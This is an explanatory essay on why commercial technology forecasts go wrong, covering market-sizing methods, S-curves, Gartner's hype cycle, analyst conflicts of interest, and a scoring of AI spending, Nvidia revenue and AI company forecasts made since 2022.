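Analysts may expect too much of fast-growing companies because they misread recent results, and their employers may also reward them for optimism. Market research firms also face commercial pressures, and their methods can turn a small error about growth into a large error in estimated market size.

### From interviews to a market size

A market forecast usually begins with an estimate of how much customers spent on a product in a base year. Analysts add up the sales that vendors report and interview vendors that publish no figures. They then ask buyers about their spending plans, choose a growth rate for each part of the market, and use those rates to project future spending from the base-year estimate.

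Gartner describes a more elaborate method, with a separate model for each market segment. Its analysts identify the main influences on each segment and make assumptions about them based on research, clients' questions and industry contacts. They break the results down by quarter, region and industry. Clients who can see the assumptions can replace any that look wrong, but the extra detail doesn't make the total more accurate.

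In *IT market forecasting is dangerously broken*, Chapple blames poor forecasts on their inputs. He argues that most forecasting firms rely on buyers' own spending estimates, which he considers too optimistic, and that others take private hints from vendors who expect strong sales.

Chapple's evidence comes from the forecaster Chad Huston, who sorted IT services companies into ten groups using their financial reports. None of the groups was growing by more than 5% a year, but some research firms expected the whole sector to grow by about 7%. A sector cannot grow faster than its fastest-growing part, so the forecasts were too high unless companies outside the ten groups were growing much faster. Chapple made the charge while advertising a webinar with Huston, and it is hard to check because he did not name the research firms.

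Chapple also quotes Michael Dornan, who worked at Gartner for 20 years. Dornan remembers reviewing a draft that reported another quarterly cut to a forecast after a long run of cuts, and suggesting that Gartner might not want to admit it. Such a run is a sign of bias, because forecasters who make full use of what they know should be surprised in both directions. If they have to make several cuts in a row, the first should have been larger.

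### How errors in growth compound

Forecasting 7% annual growth when the true rate is 5% makes a five-year forecast only about 10% too high. Forecasters of new markets make much larger errors in growth. Over five years, growth of 50% a year multiplies a market by 7.6, while growth of 30% multiplies it by 3.7, so a forecaster who expects 50% when the true rate is 30% will be too high by a factor of about two after five years and about four after ten.

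Errors in the base year matter too. If a firm estimates current sales at B′ and growth at g′, and the true figures are B and g, the outcome ratio after n years is

(B/B′) × [(1 + g)/(1 + g′)]^n.

The base-year part of the outcome ratio stays the same however far ahead the forecast extends, but the growth part moves further from 1 every year. If the forecaster who expected 50% growth had also overestimated current sales by 20%, the outcome ratio after five years would be 0.41. Base-year errors can be far larger than that. Estimates of American business-to-business online trade for 1998 differed almost sixfold.

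No market can grow at 50% a year forever. Forecasters often assume instead that adoption follows an S-curve and eventually levels off. The standard formula is

N(t) = K / (1 + exp(−r(t − t0))),

where N(t) is the number of users at time t, K is the ceiling, r is the initial growth rate and t0 is the time when the market reaches half its ceiling. Long before t0, the exponential term is much larger than 1, so the formula is approximately

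N(t) ≈ K exp(−r × t0) × exp(rt).

This is exponential growth. Forecasters can estimate r and the product K exp(−r × t0) from early sales, but not K and t0 separately. Early sales can therefore be almost the same whether sales eventually reach a small ceiling soon or a large one late.

Suppose two products both start with r = 0.5, or growth of about 65% a year. One has a ceiling of 100 million users and reaches half of it in year 10. The other has a ceiling of a billion and reaches half of it 4.6 years later. The table shows their users in millions.

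| Year | Ceiling of 100 million | Ceiling of 1 billion | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 4.7 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 6 | 12 | 13 | 14 |
| 10 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 15 | 92 | 549 | 1,218 |
| 20 | 99 | 937 | 14,841 |

After four years, the two products' user numbers differ by less than 5%, although one will eventually have ten times as many users. The smaller market grew by 62% in the fourth year and the larger by 65%, and few market counts are accurate enough to detect that difference. On an S-curve, the growth rate is r(1 − N/K), where r is the initial rate, N is the current number of users and K is the eventual number, so a market that is 5% full is growing at a rate only 5% below its initial one. A manufacturer may already have built its factories by the time the slowdown is obvious.

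Forecasters therefore have to estimate the ceiling from something other than early sales, such as the number of people who might want the product at a given price. That estimate can also go out of date. As mobile phones became cheaper, their potential buyers grew from travelling professionals to almost everyone, and no one could have predicted this by fitting an S-curve to early sales.

### The hype cycle

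Gartner's best-known chart, the hype cycle, covers technologies that have hardly any sales to extrapolate. The Gartner analyst Jackie Fenn introduced it in 1995, and it plots the attention a technology receives as it matures. *Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles* (Linden and Fenn, 2003) describes its stages. A breakthrough or public demonstration attracts publicity, which grows to a "peak of inflated expectations" while almost nobody uses the technology. Early products disappoint, some vendors fail, and attention falls into a "trough of disillusionment". Better products then bring a slower recovery, and the curve ends when about 30% of the intended users have adopted the technology.

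Gartner's hype cycle chart implies dates but doesn't forecast market size. Linden and Fenn expected a normal technology to pass through the whole cycle in five to eight years, a fast one in two to four, and a slow one in ten to twenty. Gartner's analysts decided each technology's position by consensus. In the early stages, they relied more on the amount of hype than on how mature the technology seemed.

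Linden and Fenn also listed many exceptions to the hype cycle. Instant messaging spread without a peak or a trough. "Ghost" technologies, such as video on demand, worked but interested too few users. "Phoenix" technologies, including AI, went through enthusiasm and disappointment repeatedly. These exceptions make almost any single technology's history compatible with the hype cycle, so a useful test would measure how many technologies follow the main curve.

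Michael Mullany, a venture capital investor, reviewed two decades of Gartner's charts in Machine Learning Times' *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016). According to *Worth Reading* (2020), a summary of his conclusions, many of the technologies died out, and some major ones went unnoticed while they were becoming mainstream. Wikipedia's *Gartner hype cycle* reports that The Economist tested the pattern more broadly in 2024. It estimated that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies went from excitement through disappointment to wide use, and that six in ten of those that reached the disappointment stage never recovered.

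These tests may be a little harsh because, as Linden and Fenn point out, a technology can disappear from the charts when it splits in two or becomes part of another product. But the low recovery rate matters because of how companies use the chart. Fenn said in an interview for *Managed Channels in the Wild Sea of Hype*, a chapter of Pollock and Williams's *After Hype* (2026), that the chart began as an "adopter beware" message. It later became a guide to timing investments, and some companies now look for technologies just emerging from the trough, hoping to get ahead of competitors. On The Economist's figures, a company that picked technologies from the trough at random would more often than not choose one that didn't recover.

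### What a failed prediction costs the forecaster

In *The business of expectations*, Neil Pollock and Robin Williams (2010), who study the analyst industry, describe seeing a Gartner analyst review his own failed predictions in front of more than 200 people at an annual industry conference. He read out old slides and asked the audience to vote by show of hands. In 1996 he had predicted that distance learning would be a mainstream activity on 80% of campuses by 2001. About ten years later, very few people in the audience thought this had happened.

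The analyst had also predicted that Western Governors University, an online university planned by a group of American states, would have a dramatic impact on higher education. When the audience laughed at this, he replied that the plan had at least frightened university presidents into thinking about technology. Pollock and Williams treat the university as largely a failure, but the forecast was early rather than wrong, because the university has since become one of the largest in the United States.

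The failed forecasts seem to have done the analyst little harm. Pollock and Williams conclude that firms release some predictions mainly to provoke interest, and don't defend them or build on them afterwards. The episode suggests that a firm can publish a prediction with a specific date without risking much of its reputation. But one friendly conference is not enough to show that clients never punish bad forecasts, and an audience may respect an analyst who admits mistakes.

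Gartner took more care over its rankings of vendors. Its Magic Quadrant places the vendors in a market on a chart according to their "completeness of vision" and "ability to execute". Customers use the chart to decide what to buy, and vendors who are placed badly complain. A senior Gartner analyst told Pollock and Williams that a publication took him 42 days to get through review, and that 16 or 17 people might check a controversial one. Even so, a manager at a software company complained that his firm had disproved every sentence of one assessment, and that this had only made the analyst more negative.

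Pollock and Williams also saw how much Gartner's opinion could influence a sale. One of them spent almost a year observing an English council that was choosing a system for managing its dealings with the public. The council favoured a young company until Gartner's analysts said they had never heard of it and advised against its proposal. Another Gartner analyst later met the company and was impressed, but some council staff had already turned against it, and the council soon dropped it. Gartner's opinion was probably not the only reason, but an analyst firm that predicts which vendors will succeed can help make its predictions come true. A good record on such predictions may therefore partly reflect influence rather than foresight.

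Gartner bars its analysts from owning shares in companies or sectors they cover, according to its *Ombuds FAQs*. This removes one conflict of interest, but Gartner still sells research to the vendors whose markets it forecasts.

### Rewards for optimistic stock analysts

The evidence on incentives is stronger for stock analysts, because researchers can compare analysts' forecasts with their later careers. Hong and Kubik (2003), in *Analyzing the Analysts*, followed about 12,000 analysts at about 600 brokerage firms from 1983 to 2000. They had no data on pay, so they looked at moves between prestigious firms, such as Goldman Sachs and Merrill Lynch, and less prestigious ones.

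Accuracy and optimism both helped analysts' careers. Extremely accurate analysts were 52% more likely than others to move to a more prestigious firm, and extremely inaccurate ones were 62% more likely to move to a less prestigious one. Even after Hong and Kubik controlled for accuracy, analysts who often forecast higher profits than the consensus were 90% more likely to move up and 38% less likely to move down.

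Hong and Kubik think brokers valued optimistic analysts for helping to sell shares and win banking business. Investment banks earn fees by underwriting shares, which means arranging their sale to the public, and favourable research makes the shares easier to sell. Two further results support this explanation. Accuracy mattered less to the careers of analysts who covered shares that their own employers had underwritten. It also mattered less during the internet boom of 1996 to 2000 than in the preceding decade, and slightly weaker evidence suggests that optimism mattered more during the boom.

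Job moves only indirectly measure what employers wanted, but Hong and Kubik cite press reports of a similar case. Jonathan Cohen, an analyst at Merrill Lynch who used valuation models, could not accept the figures that technology companies' managers gave him. After he left, Merrill Lynch hired Henry Blodget, who was willing to follow managers' optimistic projections.

Analysts may want to please a company for information as well as for banking fees. Ke and Yu (2006) found evidence that analysts used biased profit forecasts to get better access to managers' private information. The results were the same whether or not the analyst's employer had an investment banking business, so separating research from banking would not remove this motive.

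In Software Memories' *Historical notes on artificial intelligence* (2015), a former analyst describes his own conflicts of interest during the 1980s AI boom. He admits that he earned investment banking fees by encouraging people to invest in three AI companies, Teknowledge, Artificial Intelligence Corporation and Symbolics. All three investments lost money. He also had friends at AI companies and performed a satirical song at one firm's staff party.

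Software Memories' *AI memories* recounts how its author earned his largest banking bonus by helping Teknowledge, which sold tools for building expert systems, raise money. The company's standard demonstration was a program that chose a wine to go with a meal. It used about 40 rules, while a good product of the time could handle hundreds. When he suggested a more serious demonstration, the company said it lacked the resources. This made him suspect that the technology was hard to use, and he now thinks he should have taken that suspicion more seriously. He was earning fees for encouraging investment in the company, and he had seen a warning sign that investors would have wanted to know about. One man's memories, written some thirty years later, can't show how common such conflicts were.

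### The 2003 settlement

In April 2003, ten large investment firms agreed to pay $1.4 billion to settle American regulators' charges over their research, according to FINRA's *2003 Global Settlement*. The US Securities and Exchange Commission accused Merrill Lynch, Credit Suisse First Boston and Salomon Smith Barney of issuing fraudulent research. It accused other firms of making exaggerated claims or publishing opinions with no reasonable basis. Henry Blodget, a former Merrill Lynch analyst, paid $4 million and accepted a permanent ban from the industry. Neither he nor the firms admitted or denied the charges.

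The settlement required the firms to separate research from investment banking. They could no longer let bankers evaluate analysts or tie analysts' pay to banking revenue, and instead had to tie it in significant part to the quality and accuracy of their research. Each firm also had to publish its analysts' ratings, price targets and profit forecasts every quarter, which made it easier for outsiders to check their accuracy.

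These rules did not end career pressure on analysts. *Career Concerns of Banking Analysts*, by Horton, Serafeim and Wu, examines analysts who cover banks and might want to work for one of them. Their first forecast of the year was relatively optimistic for a possible future employer, and their last was relatively pessimistic. A high early forecast makes the bank look good, and a low final one is easier for the bank to beat. The pattern did not appear for banks that were unlikely to hire the analyst, and it became stronger after the settlement.

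In December 2025 the SEC agreed to end the settlement's remaining requirements (*Global Research Analyst Settlement*, 2025), and a court has since approved the change. A rule from FINRA, the brokerage industry's own regulator, now covers the same conflicts. FINRA's president, Robert Cook, defends the decision in *Time to Move On*, noting that the rule also applies to more than 250 firms outside the settlement and that analysts at several firms bound by the settlement improperly sought banking business in 2014. Arthur Levitt, a former SEC chairman, objected that the settlement was still needed, especially its requirement that a chaperone attend every conversation between analysts and bankers. Cook is defending his own organisation's rule, but his 2014 example shows that the settlement had not stopped such behaviour.

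### What clients get for their money

Clients have kept paying for commercial research despite its errors. Pollock and Williams, in *How Industry Analysts Shape the Digital Future*, put the industry analysts' market at $6 billion, divided among several hundred firms. A single hype cycle report cost $7,500, according to WHYY's *Believe the hype*. These sales show that clients find the research useful, but they are weak evidence that the forecasts are accurate. Clients also buy advice and vendor rankings, and a manager who needs approval for a large purchase may value an outside figure without fully believing it.

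Commercial incentives do not always produce optimism. The mobile phone forecasts were far too low, though many came from companies with phones or networks to sell. Some stock analysts deliberately forecast low profits, according to *Analyst Forecast Consistency*, because employers and clients reward consistent errors. An analyst who is always five cents a share too low can be more useful than one who is three cents off in either direction, since a client who knows the pattern can add five cents. The benefits of consistency were greater where large institutional investors were more involved, perhaps because they are better at making such corrections.

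A forecast may also be useful because it helps firms coordinate. *The consequences of our expectations* (Carrigan, 2019) summarises the sociologist Jens Beckert's argument that shared expectations give people a common focus and influence where they invest. The usual example is Moore's law, the 1960s prediction that computer chips would keep getting more complex at a steady rate. A company that makes chip-making machines will develop a new generation only if it expects chip makers to buy them, and chip makers can plan new chips only if they expect the machines to exist. If both believe the prediction, both can invest, which helps make it true.

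This is a real benefit, but it can encourage exaggeration. Innovators often set their first promises high to attract sponsors, according to research that Pollock and Williams cite, so a forecast that is good at attracting partners may be a poor guide to future sales. Belief in a forecast also doesn't guarantee that it comes true. Gartner and IDC both expected Windows Phone to come second, but phone buyers chose other products.

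Acting on a forecast sometimes makes it less accurate. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie uses the term "counterperformativity" for cases where people's use of an economic theory makes the market behave less like the theory. Similarly, during the fibre boom of the late 1990s, forecasts of a shortage led builders to create a glut.

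## Forecasts of artificial intelligence made since 2022

Most AI forecasts made since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 are not yet due. Those due by the end of 2026 cover spending on AI, the revenue of AI companies, AI's effects on businesses and workers, and what AI systems can do. Nearly all the forecasts of spending and revenue were too low. Far fewer forecasts of AI's effects and abilities can be scored, and their results are mixed. Results for 2026 are provisional because the year isn't over.

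### Capital spending

Capital spending (spending on long-lived assets such as buildings and machines) by Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft rose from $251 billion in 2024 to $416 billion in 2025, according to Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective*. Most of it now goes on data centres. The totals include servers acquired through leases, as well as Amazon's warehouses and trucks.

At the start of both 2024 and 2025, stock analysts' consensus estimates implied that hyperscalers' capital spending would grow by about 20% that year, but it grew by more than 50% both times, according to Goldman Sachs' *Why AI Companies May Invest More than $500 Billion in 2026* (2025). Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows spending of $154 billion in 2023, $241 billion in 2024 and $416 billion in 2025. Growth of 20% would have meant $185 billion in 2024 and $289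 billion in 2025, so the outcome ratios are 1.30 and 1.44.

The estimates for 2026 were about as far off. The consensus was $465 billion in the autumn of 2025 and $527 billion that December. Fitzgerald (2026) reports in *Follow the CAPEX* that the four companies had spent more than $515 billion by the end of September 2026, and that their plans for the full year totaled $720 billion to $740 billion. If they spend that much, the December estimate would have an outcome ratio of about 1.4. *The AI Spending Boom is Outrunning Wall Street Estimates* (Barron's, 2026) also counts Oracle and arrives at about $800 billion, which would make the ratio 1.5. Goldman Sachs doesn't list the companies in its group, so either comparison could be right.

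A naive forecast that spending would grow at the previous year's rate would have beaten the analysts in two of the three years. Spending dipped in 2023, so this method would have given only $149 billion for 2024, which is worse than the consensus. But it would have given $377 billion for 2025 and between $690 billion and $720 billion for 2026, depending on whose figure for 2024 one uses, both within about 10% of the outcome.

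The analysts wrongly expected an immediate slowdown. In December 2025 they thought year-on-year growth would fall from 75% in the third quarter of 2025 to 25% by the end of 2026. The four companies' spending grew by 84% in the third quarter of 2026. Forecasters of mobile phones made the same mistake in 1995. The mistake is understandable, because growth has to slow eventually. If spending grew by 70% a year from 2025, it would reach almost $6 trillion in 2030, or about a fifth of what the American economy now produces.

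Goldman Sachs came closer by looking at earlier investment booms. It noted that spending in several of them had peaked at 1.5% or more of national output, compared with about 0.8% for AI. To match the peak of the telecom boom of the late 1990s, the companies would have had to spend $700 billion in 2026. Goldman Sachs therefore thought that spending might exceed the consensus by as much as $200 billion and reach $727 billion. The four companies now plan to spend almost exactly that amount, although Goldman Sachs offered it as an upper possibility and not as its forecast.

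The companies underestimated their own spending too. In February 2025 Google's parent company, Alphabet, said it would spend $75 billion that year, almost 30% more than the market expected, according to UBS's *Raising our big tech capex forecast* (2025). It spent $91.5 billion, an outcome ratio of 1.22 for its own plan and nearly 1.6 for the market's expectation. For 2026, analysts expected Alphabet to spend $115 billion, but two months later it announced a plan for about $180 billion, as Carson Group's *Big Tech Capex Plans Are Ballooning* notes. Alphabet has since raised the plan to about $200 billion. The hedge fund Bridgewater wrote that the four largest spenders had "continually blown past" both the consensus and their own guidance.

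NASA's control over space projects probably helped it forecast them. Alphabet's control over its budget seems to have reduced the error in its spending forecasts but not eliminated it. Alphabet may also have had a reason to announce cautious spending plans. Its shares fell 7% the day after it raised the top of its 2026 spending range from $190 billion to $205 billion, according to Barron's.

Definitions varied even for spending forecasts. CFO Dive (2025) reported a UBS forecast that the "big four" technology companies might spend up to $280 billion in 2025. A UBS spokesperson said the four were Amazon, Apple, Alphabet and Meta, although most counts include Microsoft instead of Apple. The forecast was too low under either definition, because Amazon, Alphabet and Meta alone spent $298 billion. Adding Microsoft brings the total to $416 billion, about 1.5 times the forecast.

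UBS's *Raising our tech forecasts amid solid results* (2025) also forecast worldwide AI spending of $375 billion in 2025 and $500 billion in 2026. Nobody reports that total directly, but if even 70% of the four companies' planned spending for 2026 is for AI, those four alone will exceed UBS's forecast for that year.

### Nvidia's revenue

Nvidia designs many of the chips that go into AI data centres, so much of its revenue is the same money that buyers count as spending. Its fiscal years end in late January, so fiscal 2026 roughly matches calendar 2025.

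In January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release, analysts expected Nvidia's data-centre business to bring in $4.9 billion in the quarter ending in January 2024, according to Visible Alpha's *Nvidia (NVDA) Earnings Preview* (2024). It brought in $18.4 billion, 3.8 times the forecast. Nvidia reported that its total revenue for the quarter rose 265% from a year earlier, to $22.1 billion.

Analysts then raised their forecasts steeply, but the new forecasts were still too low. In February 2024 they expected Nvidia's data-centre revenue to be $84 billion in fiscal 2025 and $103.6 billion in fiscal 2026. Nvidia (2026) reported about $115 billion and $193.7 billion, which gives outcome ratios of 1.37 and 1.87. The consensus was still much more accurate than a simple extrapolation over the two years. Data-centre revenue had roughly tripled in fiscal 2024, to about $47 billion, and two more years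 of tripling would have brought it to more than $400 billion, over twice the actual figure.

By February 2026, extrapolation had become a better method than relying on analysts' forecasts. Analysts expected Nvidia's revenue to be about $315 billion in fiscal 2027, according to the investment research firm Zacks. Nvidia announced in November that it had taken in about $293 billion in the first three quarters, including $115.8 billion in the third. It expects nearly $130 billion in the fourth (Blackwood, 2026, *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion*). If it meets that forecast, its revenue for the year will be about $423 billion, an outcome ratio of 1.34 for the analysts. Extrapolating the previous year's growth of 65% would have given a forecast of $357 billion and a ratio of 1.18. Both ratios could still change because Nvidia's fiscal year doesn't end until late January 2027.

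Analysts' forecasts varied widely around the consensus. In February 2024, their forecasts of Nvidia's data-centre revenue for fiscal 2026 ranged from $76.7 billion to $197.4 billion, and the highest was only 2% above the outcome. In February 2025, the most pessimistic analyst expected Nvidia's total revenue to start falling in fiscal 2027, while the most optimistic expected it to triple from its fiscal 2025 level, according to S&P Global's *Blackwell progress key to upcoming NVIDIA earnings* (2025). Nvidia (2025) reported revenue of $130.5 billion for fiscal 2025, so tripling would mean about $390 billion, which the company now looks likely to exceed.

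Always believing the most optimistic analyst would still be a bad rule, because companies with the highest growth forecasts have on average fallen far short of them. Nvidia gets this much attention because it was one of the rare winners.

Analysts' forecasts of Nvidia's data-centre revenue for the quarter ending in July 2026 became more accurate as the results approached. They expected $56.4 billion in June 2025 and $85.7 billion two days before the results, according to a second *Nvidia earnings preview* by Otto (2026). Nvidia (2026) reported $89.0 billion, so the outcome ratio fell from 1.58 to 1.04. Some of the remaining error probably comes from Nvidia's cautious guidance, which analysts watch closely. Nvidia forecast revenue of $78 billion, plus or minus 2%, for the first quarter of fiscal 2027 and took in about $81.5 billion. Its latest forecast was again higher than Wall Street's,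 according to *Nvidia says Q4 sales—the first Jensen-free quarter—will beat Wall Street targets* by Oreskovic (2026).

Even after a quarter had ended, analysts knew far more about total revenue than about revenue from individual products. *Nvidia earnings preview* (Otto, 2026) reports that in February 2026 their estimates of Nvidia's data-centre revenue for the quarter that had just ended ranged from $56.9 billion to $62.6 billion. Their estimates for one family of chips, Blackwell, ranged from $7.1 billion to $53.8 billion. Gartner's 2011 smartphone forecast was also weaker on the parts of the market than on the total.

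### The revenue of AI companies

OpenAI's early projections were also too low. In December 2022 Reuters reported that the company had told investors to expect $200 million in revenue in 2023 and $1 billion in 2024. Revenue in 2024 was about $3.7 billion, or 3.7 times the projection. OpenAI's next known projection, in documents described by The New York Times in September 2024, was much closer. It projected $11.6 billion for 2025 and took in about $13 billion, or 1.1 times the projection.

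OpenAI also said that its annualized revenue had passed $20 billion by the end of 2025. Dividing that figure by the $11.6 billion forecast would give a misleading ratio of 1.7, although the forecast was only slightly too low. An annualized figure is usually the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve, so for a fast-growing company it is much larger than the past year's revenue. If annualized revenue grows by the same percentage each month, from $6 billion to $20 billion over a year, the company takes in only about $12 billion that year.

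In October 2025 Reuters reported that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was aiming for annualized revenue of $9 billion by the end of that year and $20 billion to $26 billion by the end of 2026. It reached about $9 billion on schedule, and in April 2026 it said that its annualized revenue had passed $30 billion, above the top of its 2026 range. That figure could still fall, so the 2026 target can't be finally judged until the end of December.

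Both companies gave investors these numbers while raising money, when they had good reason to exaggerate, which makes the low forecasts more striking. But journalists mostly obtain, and people mostly remember, the projections of successful companies. A fair sample would include AI start-ups that promised investors rapid growth and then closed or sold themselves cheaply.

### Adoption and economic effects

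Gartner predicted in February 2024 that traditional search engine volume would fall 25% by 2026 as people turned to AI chatbots. But the research firm SparkToro estimated from a panel of internet users that Google searches rose by more than 20% in 2024. After that rise, search volume would have had to fall by more than a third for the forecast to come true.

There is no full count of searches for 2026 yet, and any count will be disputable because Gartner's forecast was about "traditional" search. Google now puts AI-written answers above many of its results, and it is unclear from the forecast whether such searches are still traditional. If they aren't, Gartner might claim it was right even though people use Google more than before.

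Gartner did better with a pessimistic forecast. In July 2024 it predicted that by the end of 2025 companies would abandon at least 30% of generative AI projects after the proof of concept, a small trial to show that an idea works. In a 2025 survey by 451 Research, part of S&P Global, the average organisation had scrapped 46% of its AI proofs of concept. The survey also covered other kinds of AI, but it suggests that Gartner was right. The forecast was also rather safe, since any rate of 30% or more would have confirmed it and companies abandon many trials of any new technology.

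Surveys of companies' intentions produced more optimistic results. Another 451 Research survey, which S&P Global cited in February 2025, found that every company surveyed had either implemented AI or planned to within twelve months. The Census Bureau, which surveys American businesses of all sizes, found fewer than one in ten using AI in mid-2025. After it widened its question, the share was still under a fifth in early 2026. 451 Research's respondents were probably larger and more interested in technology than the businesses in the Census Bureau's survey, but anyone who applied 451 Research's result to the whole economy would have been wrong by a factor of at least five. Forrester's forecasts of online trade between businesses had also relied on companies' plans.

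The largest claims about productivity and jobs mostly can't be scored yet. In 2023 Goldman Sachs estimated that generative AI could raise world output by 7% over ten years. In May 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs and raise unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. American unemployment has stayed far below that range, which rules out only the earliest dates. The forecast can't be shown wrong before 2030, and even then a miss wouldn't strictly contradict a claim about what AI "could" do.

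### Predictions by heads of AI companies

Amodei made a much more precise prediction on 10 March 2025, at the Council on Foreign Relations in New York. He expected that in three to six months "AI is writing 90 percent of the code", and that in twelve months it might be writing "essentially all of the code". The six-month limit for the 90% prediction fell in September 2025.

Amodei didn't say whose code he meant, and his prediction's score depends on whose code is counted. The software analytics company DX found late in 2025 that AI had written about 22% of the code that developers at more than 400 companies added to their products. That gives an outcome ratio of 0.24. At Google, which makes its own AI models, the share was well over 30% in April 2025, according to its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. In October 2025 Amodei said that the prediction had come true within Anthropic and at a number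 of companies it worked with.

The forecast failed if "the code" means all code, or at least most of what professional programmers write, which is the natural reading. It was nearly right about the most enthusiastic users. Amodei could see what his own engineers were doing and may have underestimated how long other companies would take to change their habits. INPUT had likewise relied on the most committed companies when it forecast sales of expert systems.

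Neither measure shows how much work AI replaced. Programmers also decide what to build, check the results and fix what goes wrong. A model that writes 90% of the lines may save programmers much less than 90% of their time, or it may produce code that nobody would otherwise have written.

Other chief executives made vaguer forecasts. In January 2025 OpenAI's Sam Altman wrote that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, may "join the workforce" that year and materially change companies' output. Mullins would have rejected this forecast because it used "may", and Altman didn't say how large a material change would be.

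### How the errors differ

The table lists the main forecasts that can be scored, at least provisionally. Consensus figures for 2024 and 2025 capital spending are calculated from expected growth.

| Forecaster | Made | Forecast | Outcome | Outcome ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock analysts | Start of 2024 | $185 billion of capital spending in 2024 | $241 billion | 1.30 |
| Stock analysts | Start of 2025 | $289 billion in 2025 | $416 billion | 1.44 |
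| Stock analysts | December 2025 | $527 billion in 2026 | $720 to $800 billion (provisional) | 1.4 to 1.5 |
| Alphabet | February 2025 | $75 billion of its own capital spending in 2025 | $91.5 billion | 1.22 |
| Stock analysts | January 2023 | $4.9 billion of Nvidia data-centre revenue in the quarter to January 2024 | $18.4 billion | 3.8 |
| Stock analysts | February 2024 | $84 billion in fiscal 2025 | $115 billion | 1.37 |
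| Stock analysts | February 2024 | $103.6 billion in fiscal 2026 | $193.7 billion | 1.87 |
| Stock analysts | February 2026 | $315 billion of total Nvidia revenue in fiscal 2027 | $423 billion (provisional) | 1.34 |
| OpenAI | 2022 | $1 billion of revenue in 2024 | $3.7 billion | 3.7 |
| OpenAI | 2024 | $11.6 billion of revenue in 2025 | About $13 billion | 1.1 |
| Anthropic | October 2025 | Annualized rate of $20 to $26 billion at the end of 2026 | Over $30 billion by April (provisional) | Over 1.15 |
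| Gartner | February 2024 | 25% fewer traditional searches by 2026 | Rise of over 20% in 2024; no 2026 count yet | Not yet known |
| Gartner | July 2024 | At least 30% of generative AI projects abandoned by the end of 2025 | About 46% in a broader survey | 1.5 |
| Amodei | March 2025 | AI writing 90% of code by September 2025 | About 22% at a wide range of companies; about 90% at Anthropic, by his account | 0.24; about 1 |

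Forecasts were too low for things that a few companies could decide quickly, such as how many data centres to build. They were more often too high, or at least too early, when millions of firms and workers had to change what they did. The evidence for overestimates is much weaker, because most of it comes from two forecasts, Gartner's on search and Amodei's on code. The record also doesn't show a general tendency to overestimate or underestimate what AI can do, because Amodei's forecast was about use as much as ability.

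The eleven ratios above 1 are also weaker evidence on spending than they seem, because they are closer to one large surprise than to eleven separate ones. The forecasts were all too low for largely the same reason. When Microsoft buys Nvidia's chips, the purchase adds to both Microsoft's capital spending and Nvidia's revenue. When OpenAI's sales grow, it rents more data centres, which encourages their owners to build.

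These forecasts are being scored in the middle of a boom, which favours optimists. A similar table of internet forecasts compiled in December 1999, before the fibre glut became obvious, would have made nearly every cautious forecast look foolish. High spending on data centres shows that companies expected demand, but not that customers will pay enough to cover the cost.

Some strain is already visible. The four largest spenders had $62 billion of cash left after capital spending in the year to September 2026, 70% less than a year earlier, according to Fitzgerald. By late August, shares in five companies that sell data-centre equipment or computing power had gained an average of 100% since January, while shares in the five biggest spenders had lost 3.6%, according to Barron's. Thoelcke (2026) reports in *Smaller AI Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out Computing Power* that some analysts began to trim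 their spending forecasts in November, although companies that rent out AI chips said customers were queuing years ahead.

Analysts could now easily overestimate spending instead. Their estimates of the five companies' spending in fiscal 2027 have risen by an average of 183% since they were first published, compared with a typical revision of 33% over the past decade. In August, analysts expected spending of more than $1 trillion in 2027. If spending stayed at its 2026 level of about $800 billion, the forecast's outcome ratio would be no more than 0.8.

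## Commercial forecasts compared with trend lines and forecasting tournaments

The poor record of commercial forecasters justifies ignoring them only if another method does better. Trend lines have predicted costs well for technologies with a long price history. Forecasting tournaments and expert panels have a weaker record on AI, where participants have mostly underestimated progress.

### Trend lines with error ranges

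Mullins found that forecasts based on a measured trend came true much more often than those based on expert opinion, but a trend line alone doesn't show how far to trust it. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) derives an error range for trend forecasts and tests it on past costs.

They assume that a technology's cost changes by roughly the same percentage each year, with random shocks. If y_t is the natural logarithm of the cost in year t, then

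y_t = y_(t−1) + μ + n_t,

where μ is the average yearly change and n_t is that year's shock. This is a random walk with drift. With an ordinary trend line, a bad year is a temporary departure and the cost should return to the line. In a random walk it doesn't return, because each year starts from wherever the last one ended, so the shocks accumulate.

To forecast τ years ahead, Farmer and Lafond take the latest cost and add τ times the average yearly change over the past m years. The forecast can go wrong because of future shocks, and also because m years of data give only an estimate of the true average. If the shocks are independent, the expected squared error is proportional to

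τ + τ²/m.

With five yearly changes as data, the squared error is 1.2 for a forecast one year ahead and 100 for one 20 years ahead, so the typical error is about nine times as large at 20 years. Using 16 yearly changes instead of five would cut the typical 20-year error by about a third.

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula by hindcasting, which means forecasting from the data available at a past date and checking the result. They made 6,391 forecasts, up to 20 years ahead, for 53 technologies ranging from transistors to Japanese beer. The errors grew with the horizon as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as independent shocks would produce. Good and bad years tended to come in runs, and once the researchers allowed for this, the predicted distribution of errors fitted well. They found no significant bias up to 11 years ahead. Beyond that, costs fell slightly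 more slowly than forecast, although few technologies had records long enough to test.

The test relies partly on hindsight. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen over the whole record, including nuclear power, which became more expensive. A forecaster in the early years of nuclear power could not have known to leave it out, so the error ranges are probably too narrow for a young technology. The method also needs a price history, and the picture telephone and the online marketplace had none when forecasters predicted great success for them.

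More elaborate trend models improve forecasts only a little. Wright's law, for example, relates cost to the total amount produced so far instead of to time. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that it was only slightly more accurate than a trend over time, and that when one method was badly wrong, the other usually was too.

### Solar power

Solar panels have one of the most consistent price trends. A watt of capacity cost $256 in 1956 and $0.82 in 2013, and the price fell by about 10% a year between 1980 and 2013. If that trend continued, a watt would cost $0.15 in 2030, in 2013 dollars. Farmer and Lafond's formula gives a 95% range of about $0.02 to $1.13, and they estimated a 5% chance that panels would be no cheaper in 2030 than in 2013.

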